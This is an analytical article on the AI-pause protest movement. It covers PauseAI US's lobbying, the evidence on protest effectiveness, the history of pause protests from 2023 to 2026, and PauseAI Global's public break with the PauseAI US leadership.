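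De Simone mostly responds to this with framing. He wrote that he presents a pause to congressional offices as "pro-safe innovation" and compares it to the regulation of aviation and nuclear power. At the Capitol he said that innovation and safety "are not antonyms". Neither point addresses how long a pause would last, which matters to a patient waiting for a new drug. He could reply, as he seems to believe, that no benefit is worth a serious risk of extinction, but that only justifies a pause if it would reduce the risk. If safety research stalled during a pause, the world would lose years of benefits and face much the same danger afterwards, so the argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* is the more serious of the two for him.

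### Duty, grandchildren and Congress

De Simone ended by telling political leaders to do their jobs, protect their constituents and negotiate a treaty. Congress can't negotiate treaties, because that is the president's job, but legislators can hold hearings, pass laws and put pressure on the White House. The volunteers were asking for some of this in their meetings that week.

De Simone gave three reasons for being there: protesters had "a moral duty to ourselves and our descendants", their grandchildren would one day ask where they had been, and change "starts with our demanding action" and holding the government accountable. The first two would be reasons to protest even if it achieved nothing. The third depends on whether protests work, and he did not explain how a rally would get a legislator to act.

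His 2024 case for lobbying was much more practical. He argued that lobbying gave PauseAI US a chance to be the first to explain the risk to an office, and that if it stayed away, legislators might hear only from groups that wanted to race China. He also advised choosing words that congressional staff would find palatable, which is very different from using language like "a coward's retort".

Part of this case is out of date, because De Simone can no longer count on being the first to raise extinction. By September 2026, extinction was a mainstream news story and Senator Sanders was convening senators for a briefing on the dangers of AI. De Simone's worry about the race narrative is as relevant as ever, since a cabinet member now makes that argument in public.

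The best-known argument for the group's protests is Elmore's. In the 2024 appeal, PauseAI US argued that most of its impact would come from moving the Overton window, even without a treaty. Elmore wrote that protests attract press coverage and make the danger feel real to people who wonder why, if AI is so dangerous, nobody is in the streets, and that public opinion then influences officials. She also argued that the group's blunt demands make more cautious organizations' requests seem reasonable, which researchers call the radical flank effect. De Simone may well agree, but he doesn't make this argument in his speech or forum comments.

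### What research says about protests

The effects of protests are hard to measure because protests tend to happen where people already support the cause. *Do protests work?*, a review by a donor to PauseAI US, therefore considers only natural experiments, in which something unrelated to public opinion changes the size of a protest. The usual example is rain, which reduces turnout, so researchers can compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with similar places that stayed dry.

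Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* found that natural experiments showed shifts of about 2 to 5 percent in public opinion and voting. Effects on policy were more mixed and depended heavily on political context. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Protests Can Swing Elections* reports larger estimates from a study of local protests and every congressional election from 1960 to 1990. In that study, a wave of conservative protests raised the Republican vote share by 6 percent on average and cut the Democratic share by 2 percent. The study compared protest activity with voting patterns, so it is more vulnerable to the problem that the rainfall method avoids.

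Some evidence also supports Elmore's radical flank argument. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ostarek and colleagues, who compared polls from just before and just after a wave of disruptive climate protests and found evidence of a radical flank effect. The fund supports climate protest, so it has an interest in the result. A critic in the discussion of *Protest movements* doubts this kind of survey because people who have just seen a protest may give the answers they think the pollster wants. The critic also points out that if researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, about 50 would find a significant effect by chance.

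None of this research is about a single rally of 100 people. The election studies cover waves of protest in many places, and the climate protesters got attention by breaking the law, which PauseAI US refuses to do. A small, lawful rally in a city full of rallies probably had very little effect on public opinion by itself. The findings are more encouraging for a long campaign with protests in many cities, and the group's local branches might eventually be able to run one.

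Campaigners sometimes point to timing instead. PauseAI notes that the British government announced its 2023 AI safety summit just five weeks after the first PauseAI protest. But governments usually take longer than that to plan a summit, and many other people were also urging Britain to act on AI. In the United States, Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views in September 2026, so even if the Overton window of American opinion has moved since De Simone spoke, it would be very hard to separate the effect of the protests from that of the post.

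## Protests outside AI companies and on international protest days

Campaigners had been protesting outside AI companies for almost three years when De Simone spoke at the Capitol. PauseAI US ran some of these protests, and groups with similar names or slogans ran the others. No known news report, announcement or organizer's account of the protests names De Simone. He may still have attended some of them, because most accounts name only two or three participants.

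### The first protests, in 2023

PauseAI counts its protest in Brussels as its first public action. Its list of past protests dates that protest to 23 May 2023, a few days after protests outside Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, so the movement may have adopted some protests that other people started. By February 2024 the list had fifteen entries, including six in London and two marked as not officially PauseAI.

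The first international protest day was 21 October 2023, eleven days before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. PauseAI and its partners announced protests in San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. A separate group, Align the World, organized the Ottawa protest. The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, a podcast interview, identifies Elmore as the organizer of a protest ahead of the summit. PauseAI US was not yet a legal body. According to PauseAI, the US group registered as a California nonprofit on 24 January 2024.

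The organizers wanted governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, with rules that apply before training starts, because a new capability is very hard to contain once somebody has it. They asked the summit's guests to put safety ahead of economic growth. They asked the companies only to say publicly that they would support a pause if one were possible, since many people in the industry had said that AI could be catastrophic but that they were locked in a race. Protesters in 2026 made a firmer version of this demand.

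The day before the protest, its organizers called it the largest AI safety protest to date. They knew how many cities were taking part but had to guess at turnout.

### OpenAI's office, February 2024

On 12 February 2024, less than three weeks after it registered, PauseAI US protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco office with a group called No AGI. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. The two groups wanted OpenAI to stop trying to build AGI and to stay out of military work. A month earlier, OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on military uses from its usage policies.

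The military demand was much smaller than the other one, since OpenAI could have met it and continued nearly all of its research. The demand also brought Elmore criticism. In a forum post in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, apparently about this protest, she admitted that she had described the protest wrongly and had to correct the description, which she called "a very unfortunate mistake". By her account, a critic thought she should have done more to fix it or dropped the demand, and planned to call for ways to stop "unilateral action" of this kind. Elmore found the criticism hurtful and thought the critic was treating an honest error as manipulation.

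In the same post, Elmore wrote that she had many volunteers but was still "a one woman show" on things like media communications, and that she had resolved to have her first employee check everything. If she had no employees yet, De Simone can't have worked on the protest as staff, though he could have been a volunteer.

### International protest days in 2024 and 2025

The next international protest day was 13 May 2024, a week before the AI summit in Seoul. In *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, Gordon (2024) reported for TIME that protests took place in thirteen countries, including the United States. She covered the one in London, where about 20 people stood outside the British science ministry and chanted "stop the race, it's not safe". If that was a typical crowd, the worldwide total was perhaps a few hundred.

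The protesters wanted governments to freeze development of new frontier models until companies agreed to thorough safety testing. Like the testing in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, this testing would not by itself stop a company from releasing a dangerous system.

The protesters had come for different reasons. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, told Gordon that demand for her work had fallen sharply since ChatGPT's release, but that she mainly feared more dangerous systems in the future. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, accused the companies of mistreating workers and stealing other people's work to train their models. Anthony Bailey, who now leads PauseAI Global's software team, held a sign comparing the AI race to Russian roulette. De Simone made the same comparison at the Capitol two years later.

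The protest got a lot of press attention for a crowd of 20. The date probably helped, because reporters were already writing about the Seoul summit. Protests in thirteen countries also sound impressive, even if each crowd is tiny. This seems to be fairly strong evidence for Elmore's claim that protests attract press coverage.

In February 2025 the movement held another protest day around the AI summit in Paris. PauseAI said it was larger than the 2024 protest day and that Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had joined. It gave no headcount, so "larger" may refer to the number of countries.

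In June 2025, PauseAI Global and PauseAI UK organized a protest at Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI described it as its biggest protest yet. It took place around the first PauseCon, so the British organizers combined training with a demonstration before PauseAI US did so in Washington.

### The conditional pause and the marches of 2026

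On 28 February 2026, marchers in London walked from OpenAI's office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI UK organized the march with Pull the Plug and other grassroots groups. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) said the marchers wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation.

*‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on the march in the AI news site Transformer, described the marchers as a new coalition with very mixed motives. Fournes told them that they disagreed about a lot and had concerns including safety, labour, democracy and art, but that they had all concluded AI development should slow down. A coalition like this can bring out far more people than a group concerned only with extinction, but its members may want different things once a government offers a compromise,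 such as payments to artists.

In San Francisco, a separate group called Stop the AI Race led marches in March and July 2026, and PauseAI took part. The group asked for a conditional pause, in which each company promises to stop developing frontier AI if every other major developer does the same. This demand is a direct response to the companies' usual excuse that they would stop but their rivals wouldn't. A company can make the promise without falling behind, because it takes effect only when its rivals stop too.

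Because of the same feature, an executive who was sure that at least one rival would refuse could sign the promise and change nothing. Somebody would also have to decide which companies count as major developers, whether Chinese companies are among them, and how to tell if a company has stopped. A pause treaty has to settle the last two questions too, but governments can send inspectors and punish cheating, and companies mostly can't do that to each other. The promise is still a useful test of sincerity, since a company that refused would have to admit that competition was not its only reason for continuing.

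Counts of the July march range from just over 100 to about 400. The lowest count would make it about the size of the Capitol rally, while 400 would make it larger than the London march in February, which the organizers put at more than 300 and called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. People join and leave a march along the way, so a head count at the start can be much lower than an honest estimate of everyone who turned up. Organizers also have a reason to prefer the higher figure.

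The London figure has the same weakness, since it also comes from the organizers. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a favourable review of that group's work, also calls the march the largest AI protest in the world, but this may just repeat the organizers' claim. Still, the crowds have probably grown. A reporter found about 20 people in London in May 2024, and even if the organizers had doubled the true number in 2026, that march would still have been several times larger. Some of the growth came from the other groups in the coalition.

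### The protests of September and October 2026

Protests became more frequent after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Fournes urged people who work in AI safety to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and politicians. He also asked supporters to attend or organize protests near them. He wanted campaigners in the United States to call on President Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and he wanted the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to convene a summit on such a treaty.

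Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reported on a 17 September rally outside Dreamforce, a large annual technology conference. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) covered campaigners outside Downing Street who wanted stronger safeguards and cited Hubinger's estimate of the risk. A protest also took place at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle. Eastman's *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026) was unfriendly and put the word "protests" in quotation marks.

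The group Irreplaceable led a national walkout on 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported on the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, where activists also called on Congress to regulate AI more thoughtfully. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner organizations, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race, but neither PauseAI Global nor PauseAI US. PauseAI Global may be absent partly because it tries to stay out of party politics and many of the partners are progressive groups.

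PauseAI US does not appear to have led any protest since September, which is surprising because the public was paying far more attention to extinction than it had in April. The group's members may have joined other people's protests, and its staff may have focused on lobbying, De Simone's main work.

### Rules for protesters, and Stop AI

PauseAI US has strict rules for its own protests. Organizers vet the signs, and protesters must keep the sidewalk clear and avoid any language that someone could read as a threat. Fleming's march to the State Department followed the same approach. PauseAI DC promised to have a permit and not to block traffic. It also offered to provide water, snacks, sunscreen and signs, which gave it a friendly way to control what was on the signs.

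Stop AI has gone much further. Its members have blockaded OpenAI's headquarters, and police have arrested several of them. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* names Stop AI's two founders, whom Elmore had thrown out of her own group, as Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter. Reichstadter was one of three people who went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices in September 2025. Someone from the San Francisco public defender's office later walked on stage at an event to serve Altman a subpoena for the Stop AI protesters' trial.

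Stop AI also calls itself nonviolent, and according to the essay *You can't trust violence*, it counts property damage as violence. PauseAI rules out property damage too, because it rejects all illegal activity. The groups disagree about whether to break the law peacefully, as many civil rights protesters did.

PauseAI US asks its protesters to meet with congressional staff as well, sometimes on the same day. De Simone would have more trouble arranging those meetings if the volunteers faced criminal charges for blocking a doorway. Lawful protests may get less coverage, since an arrest and the trial that follows can keep a protest in the news for months. The rule on threatening language became more important after the attack on Altman's home, because a photograph of one menacing sign could have dominated coverage of the Capitol rally three days later.

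The rules allow harsh criticism. A commenter in the forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* objected to protesters who chanted that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were "reckless". Another found this tame for a protest and thought it was fair to call how AI is currently developed reckless. The chant contains no threat, but it attacks the two men personally, and PauseAI Global later broke with PauseAI US over this kind of criticism.

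### PauseAI Global's break with PauseAI US

Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI Global told its supporters by email that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". It said campaigners should point out harmful actions but must not attack people's character. It argued that vilifying people makes it harder for them to change sides, and that a movement fuelled by "personal drama and shaming" won't become broad or last long. It also said such attacks were incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence.

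This went further than other statements it had published. After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* had asked members to be respectful and act in good faith. In an undated list of its values, PauseAI asks members to be friendly and reasonable but also promises not to "sugarcoat" its message. The list has no rule about character.

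The announcement hardly quoted Elmore, so people discussing it brought in other statements of hers. In a post on X, she had written that it was wrong to work for the AI companies or defend them, and that "this is not something we can be nice about and discuss over tea". In a blog post, she had imagined what might happen to AI developers after a near-disaster, and compared the defence that they had broken no law to one used at the Nuremberg trials. Some readers took this as a call for the state to punish people under laws that didn't exist when they acted. Others thought it was perfectly civilized to demand a trial for people they believed were endangering everyone. It would be hard to decide whether a sign with "Nuremberg" on it broke PauseAI US's rule about threats.

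Elmore sees confrontation as the right response to an emergency. As one sceptic summarized her case, polite criticism is too easy to ignore, an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and calling people out brings in donations and recruits. Those donations and recruits would show that the approach appeals to people who already agree with her, but not that it persuades anyone at an AI company.

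PauseAI Global's critics, some of whom also dislike Elmore's approach, thought its rule was too broad. They argued that people judge character largely by actions, and that an executive's trustworthiness matters a great deal if the public has to rely on that executive's promises. They also found it absurd to treat criticism as violence. They said that if some of Elmore's accusations were unfair, the remedy was to make accurate ones.

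A more convincing defence of PauseAI Global is that an organization should be more careful than an individual, because its volunteers repeat what it says and it can't know what an executive privately thinks. It can check that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and that he returned as chief executive, then let people decide whether to trust him. Another argument for restraint is that people who expect punishment if they lose will fight harder, so a campaign that wants AI researchers to quit should make quitting easy. Both are good reasons to avoid personal attacks, whether or not those attacks count as violence.

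Money and reputation may have played a part too. Some people in the discussion said major funders disliked PauseAI US, and others said they had hesitated to join a PauseAI group because of Elmore. PauseAI Global had often explained that the American group was separate, but a commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* told it that the public doesn't see them as separate and that each group's conduct reflects on the other. A few people suggested that PauseAI Global change its name.

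Because of the break, PauseAI Global and PauseAI US are unlikely to hold another joint protest day like those of 2024 and 2025 while Elmore leads PauseAI US. PauseAI Global said it still wanted to work with supporters in the United States, so it could organize protests there without her group, and two groups called PauseAI might then hold separate protests in the same city. Both could still join a march led by another group, such as Stop the AI Race.

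De Simone's immediate problem is recruitment, because anyone he asks to lead a local group may now have heard that the international PauseAI organization has rejected the leadership of PauseAI US. The complaints were about Elmore, and De Simone has made no known public comment on the break.
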